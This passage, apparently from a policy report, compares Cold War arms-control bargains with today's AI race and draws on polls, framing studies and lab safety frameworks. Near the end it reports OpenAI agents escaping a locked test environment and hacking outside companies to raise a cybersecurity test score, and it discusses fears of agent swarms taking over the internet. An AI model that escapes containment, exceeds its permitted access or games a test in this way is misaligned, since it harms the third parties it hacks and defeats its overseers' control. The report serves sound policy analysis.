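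Reagan is the clearest case of a leader whose fear grew while he was competing hard, because he recorded his reactions in his diary and memoirs. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In his memoirs he recalled his surprise at learning that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles.

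Fear produced by the rivalry was at most part of why Reagan turned to arms control. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, millions of people were protesting against them, and little happened until Gorbachev, who had economic reasons to cut military spending, came to power in 1985. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986. Still, Reagan's diary shows that a leader who spoke of the contest in the starkest terms could also become more afraid of catastrophe. A film, a series of frightening events and the discovery that the other side was scared seem to have changed his mind, and none of these comes automatically with talk of winning.

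### Safeguards for a test ban

The bargain behind Kennedy's 1963 test ban combined restraint with continued arming. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs would support the treaty only with four "safeguards", meant to keep the United States from falling behind rather than to prevent accidents. The government would test vigorously underground, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and get better at detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy gave the Senate written assurances, and it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

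The promise to keep arming was credible. It covered specific programmes that Congress funded and the laboratories had every reason to carry out, and senators who had made those programmes a condition of supporting the treaty could check on them. The United States conducted roughly twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it, and all the later tests were underground.

The ban on atmospheric tests was real too. Each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, so neither had to trust the other or let in inspectors. Voters also cared, because fallout was reaching their children's milk. Wiescher and Langanke note that testing had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s, and that the proportion then fell quickly as plants absorbed the carbon.

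The treaty's preamble also included a promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests, but the promise was weak because it had no deadline and no powerful agency stood to gain from keeping it. Verifying a total ban would also have required telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. Governments did not conclude a treaty banning every test until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. So Kennedy's bargain cleaned the air but did little to slow weapons development, and to get it he had to guarantee that this development would continue.

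### Missiles and talks

In December 1979 NATO made its dual-track decision. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe. NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and also offered to negotiate limits on such weapons on both sides.

The deployment plan set a number of missiles, a date and a budget, but the other side had only been invited to talks. The European governments that would host the missiles gave the talks some force. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles, and ministers needed to show that they were trying to make them unnecessary. The Dutch government put off its decision on hosting them for years. The United States, which controlled the missiles, therefore had to take part in talks to keep its allies' consent.

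That pressure could get the Americans to negotiate but not to compromise. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel NATO's planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, including those already deployed. Many people thought he had designed the offer to fail. In 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

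Four years later, under Gorbachev, the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind, nearly 2,700 in total, and to let each other's inspectors watch. Supporters of the 1979 decision argue that Moscow gave up its missiles only because NATO had deployed some to trade for them. That is plausible, since the final treaty closely resembled Reagan's offer. But Gorbachev's predecessors had faced the same missiles and left the talks. NATO's plan gave a willing Soviet leader something to bargain for, though the Soviet Union had no such leader for the plan's first six years.

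NATO's 1979 bargain worked better as arms control than as a restraint on NATO itself. The alliance committed to deploying missiles unless the Soviet Union agreed to limits, so the safer outcome depended on Moscow. A country makes the same kind of promise when it offers to slow its AI development only if China does too. That may be a sensible negotiating position, but it doesn't commit the country to any precaution if China doesn't slow down.

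### How far the cases carry

People remember these few episodes partly because of how they turned out, and a different selection would look worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, apparently in part because its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Rivals can also be closer than they seem. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. The surviving record also makes brinkmanship look safer than it was, because if a crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it.

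Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in ways that probably made leaders more careful. After Hiroshima, presidents knew that the bomb could destroy a city, and except in an accident, somebody had to decide to use it. The ignition problem is the closest parallel to loss of control, because a test alone could have caused the catastrophe. But physicists could assess that danger by comparing the energy the air would gain with the energy it would lose. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a system that might escape human control. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are warnings of a sort, but officials can overlook them much more easily than a nuclear explosion.

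## How people respond when winning and safety are presented together

Speakers who want to win the AI race safely promise both victory and safety, so their listeners hear two frames at once, one about losing to a rival and one about an accident. Kennedy made a similar double promise when he promised the Senate more weapons along with the test ban, as did NATO when it offered talks along with its missiles. Most framing experiments can't show how people react to two frames together, because the researchers gave each person only one.

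### When frames compete

In politics, when one side frames an issue one way, the other side usually frames it differently. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, included opposing frames in survey questions for Americans. One question, about government spending on the poor, told some people that the money would give the poor a chance to get ahead, others that it would mean higher taxes, and others both. Another, about letting a group with extreme views hold a rally, mentioned free speech, the risk of violence, or both.

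Hearing a single frame pushed people towards its side, while people who heard both mostly took the side that matched the values they already held. On this view, opposing frames roughly cancel out, so someone who cared most about beating China would still do so after hearing a speech about winning safely.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) thought the effect of opposing frames depended on how evenly matched they were. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, they first had people rate arguments about a plan to limit urban growth. Raters found the protection of open space a strong argument for the plan and its economic costs a strong argument against it. They found it less convincing that the plan would build stronger communities or that voters lacked the knowledge to decide such things. Chong and Druckman then gave other people different combinations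 of these arguments, sometimes repeating one. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, as Sniderman and Theriault would expect. But a strong frame beat a weak one, and repeating the weak one did little to help it.

Suppose 50 in every 100 people initially favour an AI safety-testing law. Hearing only that AI is a race cuts support to 40, and hearing only a warning about extinction raises it to 52. After people hear both, support will be about 50 if opposing frames cancel out, or close to 40 if the stronger frame wins.

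Nobody seems to have measured which of these frames is stronger. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, so a speaker who warns about both China and extinction may be combining a strong frame with a weak one. Chong and Druckman call a frame strong if people find it persuasive, so the claim that China is sprinting to superintelligence can be a strong frame even if it is false.

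In later experiments, Chong and Druckman let days or weeks pass between opposing messages, and many people gave the most weight to the one they had heard last. So a leader who talks about winning every week but about safety only at a yearly summit can't count on the two messages balancing.

### Mentioning the other side

Communication researchers have studied the closely related question of whether a speaker should bring up the other side's arguments. A one-sided message gives only reasons for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also includes reasons against it, which the speaker may refute or merely mention.

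O'Keefe combined the results of 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a summary for general readers. On topics other than advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Two-sided messages that only mentioned the opposing arguments were less persuasive than one-sided ones, and no more credible. An earlier review, *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, ranked the three kinds of message in the same order, as did the experiments in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, which used 17 messages. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they aren't fully independent. Average differences between ways of wording a message also tend to be small, and the wording that works best on average can fail on a particular subject.

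Applied to AI, this research suggests that the effect of a dual-track message depends on how the speaker connects winning and safety. Here are three invented sentences from a speech in favour of racing.

- "We must beat China to advanced AI."
- "AI carries serious risks, but we must beat China to it."
- "AI carries serious risks, which is why a careful country has to get there first."

The second speaker raises an objection without answering it, so that sentence should persuade fewer people to support racing than the first speaker's. The third speaker answers the objection and should persuade the most people. The third speaker's argument is also a short version of Aschenbrenner's, and a listener has to know quite a lot about AI policy to think of his critics' reply.

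The same findings apply to people who argue for caution. An advocate who says "China is a concern, but we need safety tests" without explaining why tests are worth the risk of falling behind would probably do better to leave China out. Or she could answer the concern, for instance by saying that a Chinese system that escaped control would endanger China as much as everyone else.

O'Keefe found that people's education and initial opinions made little difference to these results. That is some reason to expect officials to react the same way, though probably few of the studies tested officials.

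### Support for leadership on its own

Most Americans favour U.S. leadership in AI when pollsters ask only about leadership. In spring 2025, RAND surveyed 2,000 people using a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher and 37 percent gave it a 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 72 percent at 6 or higher and 38 percent at 10.

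RAND's survey is weaker evidence than RAND claims that the public shares the administration's view of AI as a contest America must win. RAND called the answer "a resounding yes", but respondents could give leadership a 10 without giving anything up for it, as they could with any other desirable goal. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China leading. It concluded that fear of Chinese leadership comes from people's general views of China rather than from fears about AI.

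Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a much lower figure than the earlier polls. In its survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent chose "somewhat important", which brings the total to 77 percent, close to the earlier polls, so the lower figure doesn't show that enthusiasm has faded since 2025. Only about one in five chose "extremely important", according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

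Older people and Republicans were more likely to think leading in AI was extremely or very important. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over thought so, compared with 26 percent of those under 30, and 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

### Making people choose

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the results of a 2025 Gallup survey that asked about both leadership and safety. Gallup partnered on the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology.

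| What Gallup asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries? | 79% said it was important |
| Should the government keep its AI safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure |

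Since 79 percent of respondents wanted to lead and 80 percent would accept slower progress to keep the rules, at least 59 percent must have given both answers. Either question alone would make the public seem to want either to race or to slow down. Zhang and Dafoe found something similar in 2018, when support for military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China (a correlation of −0.05).

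Eighty-eight percent of Democrats supported rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans and independents. Schmidt's think tank would have had little reason to want this result, which makes it more credible than a similar one from a group that campaigns for caution.

The question's wording does make caution easy to choose, though. It refers to "maintaining" rules, which sounds like leaving things alone, and it combines AI safety with data security, which appeals to people worried about their personal data. Vigers and Lall note that the survey didn't explore which rules people had in mind. The only downside in the question is slower AI development, so someone who believes that America is well ahead could choose the rules without expecting to lose anything. However, only 12 percent thought that the country was pulling ahead, and 22 percent thought it was falling behind.

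Other pollsters have attached different costs to caution.

| Poll | Who answered | What caution would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Not moving as fast as possible to be first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | American companies might be less competitive globally | A majority chose stricter rules |
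| Gallup, 2025 | A national sample of adults | Slower development | 80% chose the rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | China might take the lead in AI | A majority chose stricter rules |

The Change Research poll of April 2026 presented the harshest trade-off, and the one closest to what opponents of regulation say in public. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that even on those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, Change Research had found majorities for stricter rules among voters of every party, and a majority for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Republican support may have fallen since then, or naming China in the question may have reduced it. To find out, Change Research could give half its next sample the 2025 wording and half the 2026 wording.

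The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a more cautious path, and the wording of its poll favored that path. According to TIME, the cautious option was "a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. That option was itself a dual-track message, because people who chose it could feel they were protecting the country from its enemies. A second question in the poll offered something close to Aschenbrenner's plan. Fifty percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 percent wanted it to build one as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. People who want both winning and safety seem to like a policy that promises to use the lead for safety.

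*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and other artists whose work AI threatens. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. These figures don't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose, because the same people can support both. If, say, 85 percent supported one goal and 70 percent the other, most people would support both.

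The polls also provide very little evidence about how people view catastrophe. Respondents might have taken "stricter rules" to mean rules about chatbots for children or fake videos, and none of the questions covered how likely they thought a disaster was or what chance of one they would accept. The polls measure policy priorities, so they don't show that the public thinks AI is too dangerous to race for.

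### Reading both sides first

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the results of a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Unlike in most polls, participants considered the arguments before giving their opinion. They read a briefing on each proposal and rated arguments for and against it. Experts from both sides had checked that these arguments were the strongest available.

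| Proposal | Found the arguments against convincing | Found the arguments for convincing | Favoured it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes decisions about people's lives, before anyone uses it | 59–69% | 77–84% | 79% |
| A treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 60–64% | 74–81% | 74% |

The arguments about weapons resemble those about the AI race. One argument against the treaty was that limits on America and its allies could give their enemies an advantage. One argument for it was that the risk of such weapons getting out of control was too high. Majorities found both sides convincing, and at least a third of participants must have been convinced by an argument on each side. Three-quarters still favoured the treaty, including 75 percent of Republicans.

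The side with the better-rated arguments also won the final vote, as it would if the stronger frame had prevailed. But people also tend to find an argument convincing when they already agree with it. Everyone read both sides, so without a group that read only one side, or neither, the survey can't show that the arguments changed any minds. The results for testing AI before use fit Sniderman and Theriault's account just as well. Support was 81 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, after the White House had begun to describe regulation as an obstacle to dominance.

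Support for the weapons treaty fell from 81 to 74 percent over the same period, probably not just by chance. News about drones in Ukraine or about other countries' weapons might explain the drop, but *AI on the Battlefield?* found that hearing about other countries' weapons didn't make people less willing to cooperate on limits.

The sample came from opt-in online panels, and only 7.9 percent of those invited responded. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but this can't correct for the possibility that respondents were more willing than most people to take part in a policy briefing.

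### Choosing between packages

Politicians rarely vote on safety alone, because bills combine it with other measures. Conjoint experiments imitate this by asking people to choose between two packages, with several features of each varied at random. With enough answers, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a package's chance of being chosen. Companies use the method to learn, for example, how much more buyers would pay for a car with a longer range.

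*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment that Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran with 14,239 people, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", was made by governments or technology firms, and had national or international rules. Before each set of three pairs, people read about the benefits and risks of AI in that field. For war, the benefits included an advantage on the battlefield.

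People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of about 12 points. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of pairs. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time.

That is a clear majority, but far smaller than Gallup's 80 to 9. Part of the reason may be that the Gallup question makes the sacrifice obvious, and few people like to tell a pollster that they would give up safety. In a conjoint experiment, people can choose innovation without drawing attention to it, because the two packages may differ in other ways too. Careless answers would also pull the result towards 50 percent, and 39 percent of participants failed an attention check. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among those who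 passed.

Participants also rated each proposal separately from 1 to 7, and even the less popular kinds scored above the midpoint. In both the polls and the experiment, people approved of nearly everything when they rated it alone and revealed a ranking only when they had to choose.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weakest in India and in China, where it could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). People in the other five countries leaned towards international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This might be because China and the United States are supposedly racing, but people in any large, powerful country might be less keen on international rules.

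Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. If race talk lowered perceived risk, it could also weaken the demand for safety rules, but they only measured people's views of the risk and didn't try to change them. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, a group that includes most senior officials, favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

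None of the proposals mentioned a rival, and innovation isn't the same as beating China. A future experiment could also state in each package which country ends up ahead in AI and the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose people were 6 percentage points more likely to choose a package if America was ahead, and 3 points less likely for each extra percentage point of catastrophic risk. They would then be treating the lead as worth about two percentage points of risk. This would measure acceptable risk without asking anyone to name a figure, which a quarter of the practitioners in the IST survey felt too uncertain to do.

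### What a leader can promise

A politician can promise both goals and offend hardly anyone. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent of the public supported leading and 80 percent supported keeping the safety rules. If Sniderman and Theriault are right, listeners will decide for themselves which goal the politician puts first. A Republican in his seventies will probably hear a promise to lead, with some sensible precautions, while a student may hear a promise of precautions from a politician who mentions leading only because he has to say something about China. Neither would know what the politician would do if a safety test threatened the country's lead.

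Leaders can put off choosing between winning and safety for a long time by adopting policies that serve both. These include stopping exports of powerful AI models to countries such as China, which 63 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported, and protecting those models from theft. The two goals conflict when, for example, a safety test would delay a release by three months and a rival is two months behind, and few voters will know that a decision was made.

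A leader who openly put safety first would apparently have the public's support, even among Republicans. But a forced choice in a poll doesn't measure how much people care. Someone who chooses stricter rules may still vote on petrol prices, while AI companies care a great deal about the rules and can spend heavily to oppose them. Support for rules may also shrink when people learn who would enforce them. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which nearly two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly, yet 67 percent didn't trust the government to regulate it. Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts (72 percent) to the government (48 percent) for testing AI systems before release.

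An official who promises both winning and safety may sincerely believe that the two will never conflict. A balance between speed and safety was also the most popular answer among the practitioners IST surveyed. But a cynical official would give much the same speech as a sincere one, so the wording is poor evidence of how either ranks the danger. Asking them how long a delay they would accept for a safety test, and who would have the power to impose it, would reveal more.

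## Whether money and authority follow promises of safety

An official who says how long a delay she would accept is only making a promise. What her government pays for and whom it allows to stop a project are better evidence of its commitment to safety. For instance, NATO's 1979 offer of arms talks was much vaguer than the missile plan that came with it.

Four tests help to tell a commitment to safety from words about it.

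| Test | Question | An answer that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Does safety work have money of its own? | A fixed sum that managers can't move to other work |
| Authority | Can someone stop a project because it is dangerous? | A regulator or committee that can refuse a release and gains nothing from allowing it |
| Conflict rule | What happens when safety and speed conflict? | A written rule, such as no release until the tests are finished |
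| Rival | Does the promise hold when a competitor moves ahead? | A precaution that applies whatever competitors do |

The tests measure policy priority, so a government could fail all four and still think AI is very dangerous. A company can also have good reasons for making a promise that fails the rival test, since stopping alone doesn't always make anyone safer. But listeners ought to know that the promise is conditional, and speeches rarely include that condition.

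### What governments have paid for

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan has more about safety in its body than in its introduction. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policies, lists interpretability (the study of why a model gives the answers it does), evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the subjects covered. The plan proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Its rationale is that developers often can't explain a model's output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. Here competition strengthened the case for safety research, because an army can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

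The White House plan didn't attach a sum of money to the programme, and it couldn't appropriate any, because Congress sets agencies' budgets. DARPA can pay for some of the work from its existing budget. Another partner, the National Science Foundation, was facing a cut. In May 2025, two months before the plan came out, the White House had asked Congress to reduce the foundation's budget by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion, while trying to spare AI research. Congress refused and gave the foundation about $8.75 billion in January 2026. The plan itself didn't back its promise of safety with a budget, though agencies may have found money for parts of it.

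Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. A month earlier the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said Britain must act to "win the global race" in AI. Yet the institute kept its budget of about £66 million a year, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research with outside partners.

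The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center's staff still test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but they also track America's position in the race by assessing rivals' systems. In September 2025 the center reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security.

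Neither institute passes the authority test. Companies let them examine models under voluntary agreements, and neither can forbid a release.

Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in its first budget, for fiscal year 2024. Federal civilian agencies requested about $1.9 billion for AI research and development that year, according to the government's annual count. The institute's budget was therefore at most about 0.5 percent of that request, which gives a rough comparison between safety spending and total spending on AI.

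On the safety side, that ratio leaves out the National Science Foundation's research grants, the Pentagon's work on protecting AI from attack, and what the institute's parent agency spends on measuring AI. If these came to four times the institute's budget, the share would be 2.6 percent. On the other side, it leaves out military AI and everything companies spend, and including them would make the share much smaller. The ratio also compares money Congress approved with money agencies only requested. And a small share doesn't prove neglect, because testing a model costs far less than building one.

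Comparing the two institutes avoids some of these problems. The British institute gets roughly eight times the American institute's first budget, even though Britain has a much smaller economy and the leaders of both countries talked about winning. Race talk evidently doesn't determine how much a government spends on safety.

### Development and security in China

China's leaders put both goals into a standard phrase, usually translated as "coordinating development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover anything from industrial accidents to political dissent. Under the government's 2023 rules on generative AI, the state is supposed to give development and security equal weight.

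China has backed its safety promises with more authority than Britain or the United States has. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment and register its model, and regulators can refuse. But the assessment mostly covers what the chatbot says, especially about politics. The rules also exempt models that developers don't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover a system that escaped control inside a laboratory.

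Giving two goals equal weight doesn't settle which takes priority when they conflict. In April 2023, regulators proposed making companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data. Companies and scholars objected, and by July the regulators had favored development, asking only for effective measures to improve accuracy.

In 2024 a Chinese standards committee included loss of control in its framework on AI risks. Hyams (2026) reports in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has since argued that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and called for tighter control. Chen seems worried about losing control of the country, and rules meant to prevent that might do little about an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

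American officials have started to pair the goals in a similar way. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as an instruction to adopt AI faster and ensure that the systems in use are "robust, steerable, controllable". Another order from that month prioritises the cyber defence of government networks and aims to keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

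An officer following these instructions needs to know what to do with a model that is useful but hard to steer. In January, Hegseth had hinted at an answer by setting up a board that can waive testing requirements.

### What companies do when rivals go ahead

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping this promise until former employees talked. After the team broke up in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

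A committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release over safety. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is unclear whether these warnings reached the committee.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they would need if a model had them. All three make some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

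| Company and version | What can change because of competitors | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must first confirm that the risks really have changed, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer |
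| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Whether it adopts some of its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | It offers the measures as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It promises to delay development if it considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | It promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on risk |

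AI companies' safety commitments have become more conditional. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. That same year, Anthropic pledged not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It later allowed itself to lower them if a rival went ahead without any, and in 2026 it replaced the pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

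He argues that a careful company that stops alone loses its influence, while the world gets the dangerous system anyway. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Suppose six companies are each deciding whether to release a model without full safeguards. If the worry is that terrorists will use one to design a weapon, a single such model may be all they need, and releasing the other five would add little danger.

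But suppose each model has its own 2 percent chance of escaping human control. The sixth release then adds 1.8 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the first, and the chance that at least one model escapes is 11.4 percent. Each company could truthfully say it was adding only about two points. So competitor clauses are much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If OpenAI applied its condition about overall risk honestly, it would have to refuse in the second case.

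Anthropic's clause resembles Aschenbrenner's plan for countries, in which the leader uses its lead to be careful. It has the same gap, because a company in second place has made no promise to delay and a company in first place can decide that its lead is too small.

### A breakout and a letter

These promises came under pressure on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman, who had been a leading advocate of acceleration, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time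 to prepare.

The pause shows that someone at OpenAI could stop work, at least after an accident. It also shows that Altman's estimate of the danger, or his attention to it, could rise quickly while OpenAI was competing as hard as any other company.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. When Willison (2026) wrote about the letter in early August, it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now runs a rival company.

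In an open letter, employees of frontier US AI companies asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not say when those tools should be used. OpenAI supported the letter in similar terms, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

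A company gives up almost nothing today by asking for tools to verify a slowdown. The request could still matter a great deal, because no company or country will agree to slow down if it can't check whether the others have. Suppose a pause would benefit everyone, but inspectors could catch a cheat only one time in ten. Each company would expect its rivals to cheat, so even those that wanted the pause would keep working.

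Anthropic's leaders were also warning about the race. Willison notes that Amodei, in a statement on freely downloadable models that same month, stressed the danger that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

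He thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were then too weak to learn much from. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is about the value of extra research time and does not involve China.

He brings up China when he explains how to get the extra time. He wanted a coordinated slowdown that would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or the American lead.

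| Step | What it involves | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get ongoing access much like an employee's, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Nobody, and Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Other companies, and governments where the law stands in the way |
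| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify them | China above all |

The only step Anthropic took alone was giving outside evaluators access, which doesn't slow it down. In October it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had started work on terms that let Anthropic ask for narrow redactions in their reports but not veto the reports. The evaluators have the access they need to tell the public if the company is cutting corners, which is worth something, but Anthropic still decides whether to stop a model.

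In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic David Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here, since supervisors inside banks have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus outlined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

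A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what executives believe, since lawyers include every risk they can think of. Investors' willingness to invest despite the warning is more informative. Few of them seem to expect fear of catastrophe to hold the company back.

Amodei answered part of Karpf's objection in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

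If Congress passed such a law, it would give safety much more authority than anything the companies have promised, because the government could block risky training. The required wait would also be a rule for conflicts between safety and speed, because the law would set the delay before anyone knew how inconvenient it would be.

A rule requiring 90-day waits might not last if rivals don't wait. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls while the United States seeks agreement with China. If the American lead were nine months and Chinese developers didn't wait, three waits would use it up, and legislators would come under pressure to abolish the rule well before then. Hyams, a former technology executive on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, argues that Chinese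 companies would probably slow down too, because they advance largely by training on the outputs of American models. If half of their progress depended on this, each wait would shorten the lead by half as much, and the lead would last for six waits.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he did not make this promise conditional on what rivals do. But Anthropic itself would judge whether that point had been reached, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs.

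### The answer from the White House

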